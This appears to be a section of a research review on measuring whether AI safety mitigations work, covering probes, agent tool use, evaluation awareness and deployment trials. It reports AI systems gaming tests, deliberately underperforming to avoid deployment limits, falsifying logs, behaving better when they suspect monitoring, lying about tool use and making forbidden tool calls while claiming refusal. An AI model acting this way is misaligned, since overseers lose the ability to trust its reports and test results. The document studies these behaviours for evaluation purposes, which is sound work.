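Probes depend on the internal workings of one particular model, so an update to that model can break them even if users keep sending the same requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again.

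Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random example of what it is meant to detect than to a random example of anything else. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

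| Type of update | Combinations tested | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (three families) | 1,680 | 43–54% | 13.75% |

Each of the 2,520 combinations is one probe on one model after one update, applied to one of six layers and trained on one of five samples of the data. All come from the same two models and few updates, so they provide much less evidence about other models than 2,520 separate experiments would. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and appeared in both models.

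Some probes were also more fragile than others. Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for the personal-information probe, compared with 8% for the probe that detects requests the model should refuse. Part of this difference may be because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal information differently. A company that checked only its least fragile probe after an update could wrongly conclude that the others still worked.

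Fine-tuning seems to move the information a probe needs without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the original probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, calculating how to convert the new activations back into the old form, and giving the converted activations to the original probe. In a smaller set of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was fairly low, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the score above 0.70. But the personal-information probe, which had lost the most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as its original 0.855.

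A probe may still work after quantization, but the company also needs to check the compressed model's own behaviour. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an opinion piece about his own tests, Ferrara (2026) reports that compressed models kept refusing harmful requests and choosing unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions, but that 24% to 27% of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes at the compression levels he examined. Ferrara is uncertain whether more compression makes models more biased. His results are therefore better evidence that short tests miss the problem than that compression causes it.

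Ferrara also tried asking the model to reason before it answers, which roughly halved the share of stereotyped answers in some model families and had no effect in others. In the cases he examined, the labels on compressed models understated the compression by a factor of three to 14, so a company may need to test the exact file it ships.

### The lag between tested and current models

Outside researchers often test models that are already old by the time they publish. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compares each paper's best model with the best one available at the time of the evaluation, using an index that combines many capability benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For scale, 10.45 points is about 30% more than the difference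 between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave an evaluation date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

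The lag is also long when measured in time. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that, across 1,845 publications comparing language models, the median model was 474 days old when the publication comparing it appeared online. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. In medicine, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication, and found that it grew from about four months to 18.

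Randomised medical trials, which usually give the strongest evidence about effects, tested models a median of about 14 months older than those in other medical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to researchers' choice of models, not to how long trials take. Among studies of models still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs. Researchers may therefore be able to test newer models rigorously without rushing the tests.

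These studies cover capability evaluations, and the lag in safety tests could be longer or shorter. The tested models may also be closer to the models people use than to the best model, since many products run on older or cheaper ones. But an old model is a poor control arm for a mitigation that a company will use with a new one, because the new model may already refuse many of the requests that the mitigation would stop. If the new model can also give more dangerous help, each request that gets past the mitigation could do more harm.

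### From chat to agent work

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching records, sending messages or moving money. Companies largely use text conversations to train models to refuse harmful requests, and it isn't obvious that a model trained this way will also refuse them when it works as an agent.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests with images to 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each model answered once without tools and once with simple tools that could, for example, zoom in on the image or read its text. The share of requests not refused was higher with tools for all 11 models and on all three benchmarks. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

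The information the tools returned doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate hardly changed (34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool). Repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced failures in every model they tested. This suggests that failures arise partly because the harmful request has less influence on the answer as other material builds up. Developers could also try this repetition as a simple mitigation.

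Takehi and colleagues had no control arm without safety training, so, like Gringras, they measured scores rather than the effect of the training. But a model without safety training would probably answer nearly every harmful request, with or without tools. If so, a 5.7-point rise in failures means the training's effect is about 5.7 points smaller when the model uses tools.

The evidence is harder to interpret when the tools themselves can do harm. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each request, one for chat and one for an agent with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. They counted how often five open-weight models refused the chat version but made an unsafe tool call in the agent version.

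| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call as an agent | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The last column, Gupta and colleagues' main result, shows that a model that refuses a request in chat may still act unsafely on it when given tools. It doesn't show that the models were less safe overall as agents, because it includes only requests that a model had refused once, and some of those might have got a harmful reply on a second try in chat. It also leaves out requests that got a harmful reply in chat but led to no unsafe action when the model worked as an agent. In three of the five models, the share of unsafe tool calls was lower than the share of requests not refused in chat, though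 these are different outcomes and a harmful action can do more damage than a harmful reply.

A model can also have a low rate of unsafe actions because it rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools less than most of the other models for harmless requests. If an update made it use tools more often, its rate of unsafe actions could rise sharply even if its safety training stayed the same.

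The study also roughly measures the effect of one mitigation, a system prompt that reminds the model to act safely. Among requests refused in chat, the reminder reduced unsafe calls from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because the models didn't refuse the same set of requests under both prompts. Even so, a developer would be unwise to assume the benefit seen in Llama will appear in another model.

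A model can refuse a request and still carry it out in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models with simulated tools and found cases in all six where the model made a forbidden call and then declined the request in its final message. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt included a safety reminder. A grader that read only the final message would have counted each one as a success for the safety training.

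Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that checks each tool call and blocks forbidden ones. It reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often as before. The measured effect therefore depends on whether the company counts leaks or attempts. If the company also has tools that the software doesn't cover, the number of attempts is the better guide to the remaining risk.

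### Choosing what to test again

Gringras concludes that developers need to test safety in each configuration. The amount of testing grows quickly, since six models, four setups and four benchmarks already make 96 combinations. Checking whether an effect has changed also takes far more data than detecting the effect itself.

About 80 prompts in each arm are enough to detect a fall in failures from 40% to 20% with 80% power. To show with the same power that the effect inside a new scaffold is within 5 percentage points of the original, a company would need about 2,700 independent prompts in each arm of both tests, even if the effect hasn't changed. Using the same prompts throughout would usually reduce that number. With only 80 prompts per arm, the two estimated effects could easily differ by 15 points by chance, so a smaller estimate in the second test would be weak evidence that the effect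 had changed.

Companies can save effort by checking the most likely failures first. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. With 30% of the probes rechecked, choosing them by the program's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than choosing them from a simple table of past averages. The program also did better than such tables on types of update it hadn't seen before. It had no clear advantage on a model it hadn't seen, so a new model still needs a full set of tests.

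## Checking whether the model behaves better because it is being tested

Even with the right mix of requests, the right scaffold and the current model, a test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it. People also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect, after studies of factory workers in the 1920s. For example, a nurse may wash her hands more often while an inspector is on the ward.

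With models, the problem can start in training. Developers reward good conduct in situations that they have built for the purpose, and some of these look artificial. The training may teach the model to behave well, or to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Suppose an untrained model fails on 40% of harmful requests, whether or not it suspects a test. Two safety-trained versions then take the same test:

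| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures when it suspects a test | 19% | 5% |
| Failures when it doesn't | 19% | 40% |
| Failures in the test (suspicion in 60% of runs) | 19% | 19% |
| Effect measured in the test | 21 pp | 21 pp |
| Failures in use (suspicion in 1% of conversations) | 19% | 39.65% |
| Effect in use | 21 pp | 0.35 pp |

The test gives the same result for both versions, and would again on fresh prompts, so the effect lost in version B is due to context shift, not inflation. If the untrained model also behaved well whenever it suspected a test, the trained and untrained models would both look fairly safe, and the test would understate how much the training helps in deployment.

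### Before and after safety training

In their March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for this problem in OpenAI's o3 model. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. The term is broader than evaluation awareness. A model in real use is also metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation.

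They compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training, before any safety training, with the version OpenAI released. In the log test, the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and could falsify the record to avoid a penalty. In the quiz test, the model learns that a high score will stop it from being deployed, so it has a reason to answer badly on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Bad actions before | Bad actions after |
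|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Safety training may have worked less well than it appears from the 94.5-point fall in the log test. The released model behaved well in over 99% of runs and metagamed in writing in under 3%, so written metagaming can't explain most of the good behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model learned either to act well for the intended reasons or not to write its metagaming down. They couldn't tell which, and were still working on a way to find out.

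In the quiz test, metagaming and bad actions both increased. The released model's reasoning suggested that it was at least partly trying to avoid restrictions on its deployment or capabilities. In a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed (from 62.1% to 58.3%).

These figures compare two stages of training, and OpenAI may have changed several things between them. They can't be credited to any one mitigation.

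Metagaming had also been growing before the safety training began. During the capability training, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 stated that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on those tests. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because metagaming rose in the log test while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The incentive did matter, since the increase didn't appear in a variant of the quiz test where a low score would block deployment.

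### Counting what the model states

The simplest way to measure awareness is to have a person or another model read the reasoning and count remarks about testing. This misses anything the model doesn't write down, and it can miss unfamiliar wording. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot that o3 had come to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which used both this method and direct questions. The study tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Another model simulated the users and the software. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help.

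Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it didn't. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Mentioning a test also doesn't show that awareness changed the outcome, and models often raised the possibility but later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

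### Asking the model directly

Souly and colleagues also showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. One transcript in each pair came from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent. When the other transcript was a simulation of a similar everyday task, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. When it was a sabotage scenario, the models usually identified it as the evaluation.

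The models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes of the sabotage tasks. The simulated users and software had become convincing, but the tasks still revealed that it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, likewise found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

A model's awareness of being tested may distort the results less when it comes from the task itself. If a company gives its model the same high-stakes task in deployment, the model should be about as suspicious there as it was in the test, and the result should carry over. This only helps if such tasks come up in deployment with similar details.

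Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test. But the question itself may suggest the idea, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have considered it unprompted.

### Probing internal activity

Researchers can use probes to look for signs that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, compared probe results with stated awareness in six open-weight models (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*). They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one was framed as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. The difference in the model's activations between the two framings gave a direction that should correspond to being tested.

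They then checked whether the probes could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A typical layer would score somewhat lower, since the best was chosen from many. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in topic, style and length, although the matched pairs make it less likely that the probes mainly detect those differences.

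The models rarely expressed awareness of being tested. A grader gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies a score of zero, and nearly all the rest were weak or ambiguous cases. The correlation between the probe's score and the grader's was below 0.19 across all models and layers.

The correlations are weak partly because so few replies mention testing. Even a perfect probe would produce a correlation of only about 0.41 in the model that mentioned testing most often (6.1% of replies) and 0.07 in the one that mentioned it least often (0.17%). Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative, and in four of the six models its best correlation was no higher than the best from random directions.

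The probes had still picked up something relevant. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side in four of the models, average scores for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, though one of the four gave irregular results. The study shows that low rates of stated awareness are poor evidence of low awareness. It doesn't show how much awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers didn't measure whether the models acted more safely.

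### Adding a hint that it is a test

To find out whether a model behaves better because it is being tested, a tester has to change the model's awareness of the test and keep everything else the same. Comparing runs where the model mentions testing with runs where it doesn't is not enough, because a blatantly harmful request might cause both the mention and the refusal.

*WARP*, a study of web-browsing agents, ran this check using attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Adding a hint that the task was an evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. Adding neutral text of the same length didn't lower it, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

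A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much a hint that the model is being tested could distort a comparison between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Improvement |
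|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 pp |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 pp |

One sentence doubled the apparent improvement, though the experiment covers a single task and peralice calls the work very tentative. Other results also suggest that Fable 5.2 may have improved mainly on traps it can recognise. On a benchmark of such traps, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

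Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose worsened them substantially.

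A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test is about than on whether it recognises one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. A single awareness rate combines these cases, so it can't show how far, or in which direction, a test result is off.

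### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Developers can also reverse the Mila experiment by pushing a model's activations away from the "test" side and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card (the safety report released with the model), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set up the system. It had limited effects on other evaluations. In the same kind of test on Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models, which Anthropic called moderately concerning.

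Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. The other is that checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model detects misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and suppression has removed a useful check. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which reading is right.

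Suppression can also be incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that it reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but had much less effect on awareness the model didn't state. If so, the modest increases could understate the influence of awareness. On the other hand, strong interventions can damage a model, and some in the Mila study produced empty replies. Testers can check for such damage by pushing the activations equally hard in a random direction.

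System cards also report how common awareness is. According to an unofficial summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model thought it might be in a test but didn't say so. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice, and still found 43%. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

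Sometimes a developer decides that a test has become useless. Anthropic left the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to reflect its behavior in real situations of that kind.

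Perfect scores need the same scrutiny. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic describes a hacking exercise in which Astra also never took a forbidden shortcut, but in at least half of the runs its reasoning included discussion of how it would be graded. Its clean record in the other runs is somewhat reassuring, though awareness of being tested could have affected its behaviour there too without appearing in its reasoning. OpenAI later added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

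### Reasons for limited concern

Many models that often reason about oversight still do poorly in tests, so awareness does not reliably produce good behaviour. During o3's capability training, bad actions increased or stayed high in many tests even where metagaming was common. Fable 5.1 cheated in more than half of its runs after being told that the task was part of a benchmark. Tests can therefore still expose bad behaviour in a model that recognises them. A failure by such a model is usually more informative than a pass, although Hsu and Arnesen's results show that some failures come from misreading the purpose of the test.

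Metagaming also seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from its staff's coding sessions and about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the real setting. These rates count only cases that were stated, flagged and confirmed by hand, so the true rates could be higher.

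The low rates are reassuring about one danger, that a model in use will behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, but they are less reassuring about test results. If an effect depends on the model suspecting a test, less of it survives in use when suspicion is rarer there. In the invented example, version B's effect disappears because the model suspects a test in 60% of test runs but only 1% of real conversations.

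### Telling the explanations apart

A developer can tell versions A and B apart by running the test with and without the mitigation on two sets of prompts. One set contains a hint that it is a test, and the other contains a neutral addition of the same length. If the mitigation's effect is about the same on both sets, it probably doesn't depend on the model suspecting a test. For version A, the effect would be 21 points on both sets. For version B, it would be 35 points with a convincing hint and close to zero without one.

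The prompts without the hint must give the model little reason to suspect a test. Otherwise the model may suspect one in both conditions, and the hint will make no difference even to version B. Prompts taken from real conversations help, because models suspect a test less often when answering them in a deployment simulation than when answering ordinary test prompts. The developer should also vary the stated purpose of the test, because a general hint may have no effect where a specific one has a large one.

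A gap as large as version B's would be obvious with 200 prompts in each of the four groups, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take thousands of prompts, as it does when comparing scaffolds.

This experiment can show that good conduct doesn't depend on the hints the developer tried, but not why the model behaves well. To find that out for the o3 log test, researchers would need a measure of metagaming that works even when the model doesn't write its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are checking candidate measures against current models' written reasoning while it is still readable. They warn against simply training models to stop metagaming, because that might only make it harder to detect. After such training, a developer would see the awareness rate fall but couldn't tell whether the test had become more trustworthy.

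## Measuring the effect in deployment

To learn how much a mitigation helps its users, a company eventually has to measure its effect on their conversations. It can compare failures before and after switching the mitigation on, replay stored conversations with and without it, release it to some users first, or assign users to it at random. A before-and-after comparison gives the weakest evidence. Random assignment gives the strongest, but it requires the company to deliberately leave some users without the mitigation.

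### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison measures the total change between two periods, whatever caused it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study of this kind, in which participants used an extension that checks chatbot replies and warns about worrying ones. The extension checked replies in both weeks but showed warnings only in the second. If participants trusted chatbots less at the end, the warnings may be the reason. But by then they had also answered a survey about AI risks and spent two weeks knowing that researchers were recording their conversations.

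Failure rates also change without any mitigation. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week, the rate for a typical category varied more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from a mitigation's. Companies also tend to add mitigations after failures rise, and if the rise was partly chance, the rate would have fallen anyway.

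The design raises few ethical problems when the mitigation didn't exist in the earlier period. It is harder to defend if the company has a working tool and holds it back to collect a baseline. In the first week of the *Safety Nudges* study, participants got no warning about replies that the extension had already flagged.

### Replaying real conversations

In a replay, the company takes stored conversations, removes the final reply, and generates it again with and without the mitigation. Both versions answer the same messages, so a change in users can't explain the difference. The comparison measures the mitigation's effect on the next reply.

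A replay that scores only one reply misses effects on the rest of the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one worrying chatbot message with a safer one and simulated the rest of the conversation. The chatbot's later replies were safer too, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed, with no significant sign of fading. Scoring only one reply would miss most of that benefit. It would also miss users who rephrase a refused request until it works.

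A company can safely replay conversations through versions it would never release, because users never see the new replies. The main ethical issue is privacy. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may use the product differently, so the results may not apply to them.

### Releasing in stages

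A staged release gives the mitigation to some groups before others, so the company can compare them over the same period. Suppose it switches on a filter in Canada in March and in Australia in May. Between February and April, failures per 100,000 replies fall from 20 to 9 in Canada and from 24 to 18 in Australia.

In a before-and-after comparison for Canada, the filter appears to cut failures by 55%, from 20 to 9. But failures fell by a quarter in Australia without the filter, and the same relative fall would have taken Canada's rate from 20 to 15. The filter's effect is then the further fall from 15 to 9, or 40%. This assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the filter, which might be wrong if, for example, a school holiday changed who was using the product in only one country.

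Volunteers make a poor first group, because people who sign up early for a safety feature probably differ from everyone else. If the company has many groups and picks their order at random, a staged release becomes a randomised trial. This design is also fairly easy to justify, since everyone eventually gets the mitigation and engineers often prefer a gradual release anyway.

### Assigning users at random

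With enough users, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the mitigation. Software companies routinely run such experiments, which they call A/B tests.

Randomizing by user usually gives a less biased estimate than randomizing by conversation. If a filter blocks someone in one conversation, they may open another that is assigned to the control arm and get the harmful reply there. The filter would then have prevented nothing, but the trial would record a success for the treated arm and a failure for the control arm. Randomizing by user may not fully solve this problem, because people can switch accounts or share tricks.

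OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides a rare comparison of an offline test with A/B tests. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the relative effect didn't shrink in deployment. However, OpenAI called the live results preliminary and gave no margins of error. The two tests also measured slightly different outcomes, an offline score and the share of replies that were sycophantic. Because the comparison is between two whole models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the training OpenAI added to reduce sycophancy.

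An A/B test can still mislead if the company measures the wrong outcome. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it flattered users too much. In a passage quoted by Willison, OpenAI explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that A/B tests seemed to show users liked the model. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off. People often enjoy flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect it.

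### How many conversations rare failures need

If failures occur at rate *p*, the probability of seeing at least one in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that this probability is 95% for 100,000 conversations and a rate of 0.003%. A company that finds no failures in 100,000 conversations can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.003%, which could still mean 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

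Measuring an effect takes far more data than seeing one failure. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each arm is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the mitigation, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8, the number of standard errors in the minimum detectable effect. To detect a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005², or about 471,000 conversations in each arm.

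| Failure rate without mitigation | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Conversations per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 471,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 4.7 million |

These figures assume independent conversations and a perfect grader. Suppose the grader catches 80% of real failures but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The true fall in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.005% would then appear as 0.018% to 0.014%. The measured reduction would be 22% instead of 50%, and detecting it would take about 1.6 million conversations in each arm.

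A company can grade fewer replies by looking only at relevant conversations. For example, OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. If one in ten replies to such messages were bad, a company would need to grade about 430 replies in each arm to detect a halving of that rate. It would still need to screen about 4.3 million messages per arm to find them, and the screening must work the same way in both arms.

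Replay can be more precise than a live trial when the mitigation is a filter. The company generates one reply to each of 471,000 conversations, finds about 47 failures, and checks how many the filter stops. If it stops half, the 95% confidence interval for its relative effect runs from about 36% to 64%. In a live trial with 471,000 conversations in each arm, the interval would run from about 18% to 70%, because each arm would have different users. However, replay measures a narrower effect, since it can't include what users do next.

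### Leaving a control group without the mitigation

In that live trial, the control arm would have about 47 failures and the treated arm about 24, so the mitigation could have prevented some 23 or 24 of the control arm's failures. Few people would object to that if a failure means an invented film quotation, but a company that already has good evidence for the mitigation shouldn't withhold it if a failure means telling a suicidal teenager how to end their life.

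The company can often give the control group the existing safeguard instead of none, and give the treated group the new one. The difference between the groups then shows how much the new safeguard adds, which is usually what the company needs to know when deciding whether to upgrade. It can also keep the control group small, have someone outside the product team check the results as they come in, and agree beforehand when to stop. With a smaller control group, the trial has to run longer or include more treated users to reach the same precision.

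If the intervention is a monitor, the company could run it silently in the control arm to learn which conversations it would have stopped. This adds a lot of information, but the company would then be choosing not to act on alerts about particular people in danger. Sending the most serious alerts in both arms to a human reviewer would reduce that problem, though it would hide part of the monitor's effect.

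Releasing a mitigation to everyone at once also has risks. A suicide filter might cut off someone who was finding the conversation helpful, and without a control group the company might never notice. The case for a trial is strongest when people who know the evidence disagree about whether the mitigation helps.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of replay. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. They sampled user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and had the unreleased model reply to each one, given the conversation up to that point. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders built on GPT-5 then counted the replies in each of 20 categories. Eleven categories covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and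 most of the other nine covered dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but they preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4:

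- The simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.
- It would also do better than forecasts based on OpenAI's hard test prompts, which come from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score. It is fair to count those as misses, because prompts that no model fails can't predict a change in either direction. Without those three changes,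 the simulation would be right on nine out of ten and the hard prompts on seven.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or 6.7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
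|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

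The study didn't support the first hypothesis. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was a very good forecast for them. The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

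The simulation did better than the hard prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average score. The third hypothesis also held, since the audit found no new misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 conversations. This assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and there is little evidence for that. In hindsight, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common.

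### Changes after the release of GPT-5.4

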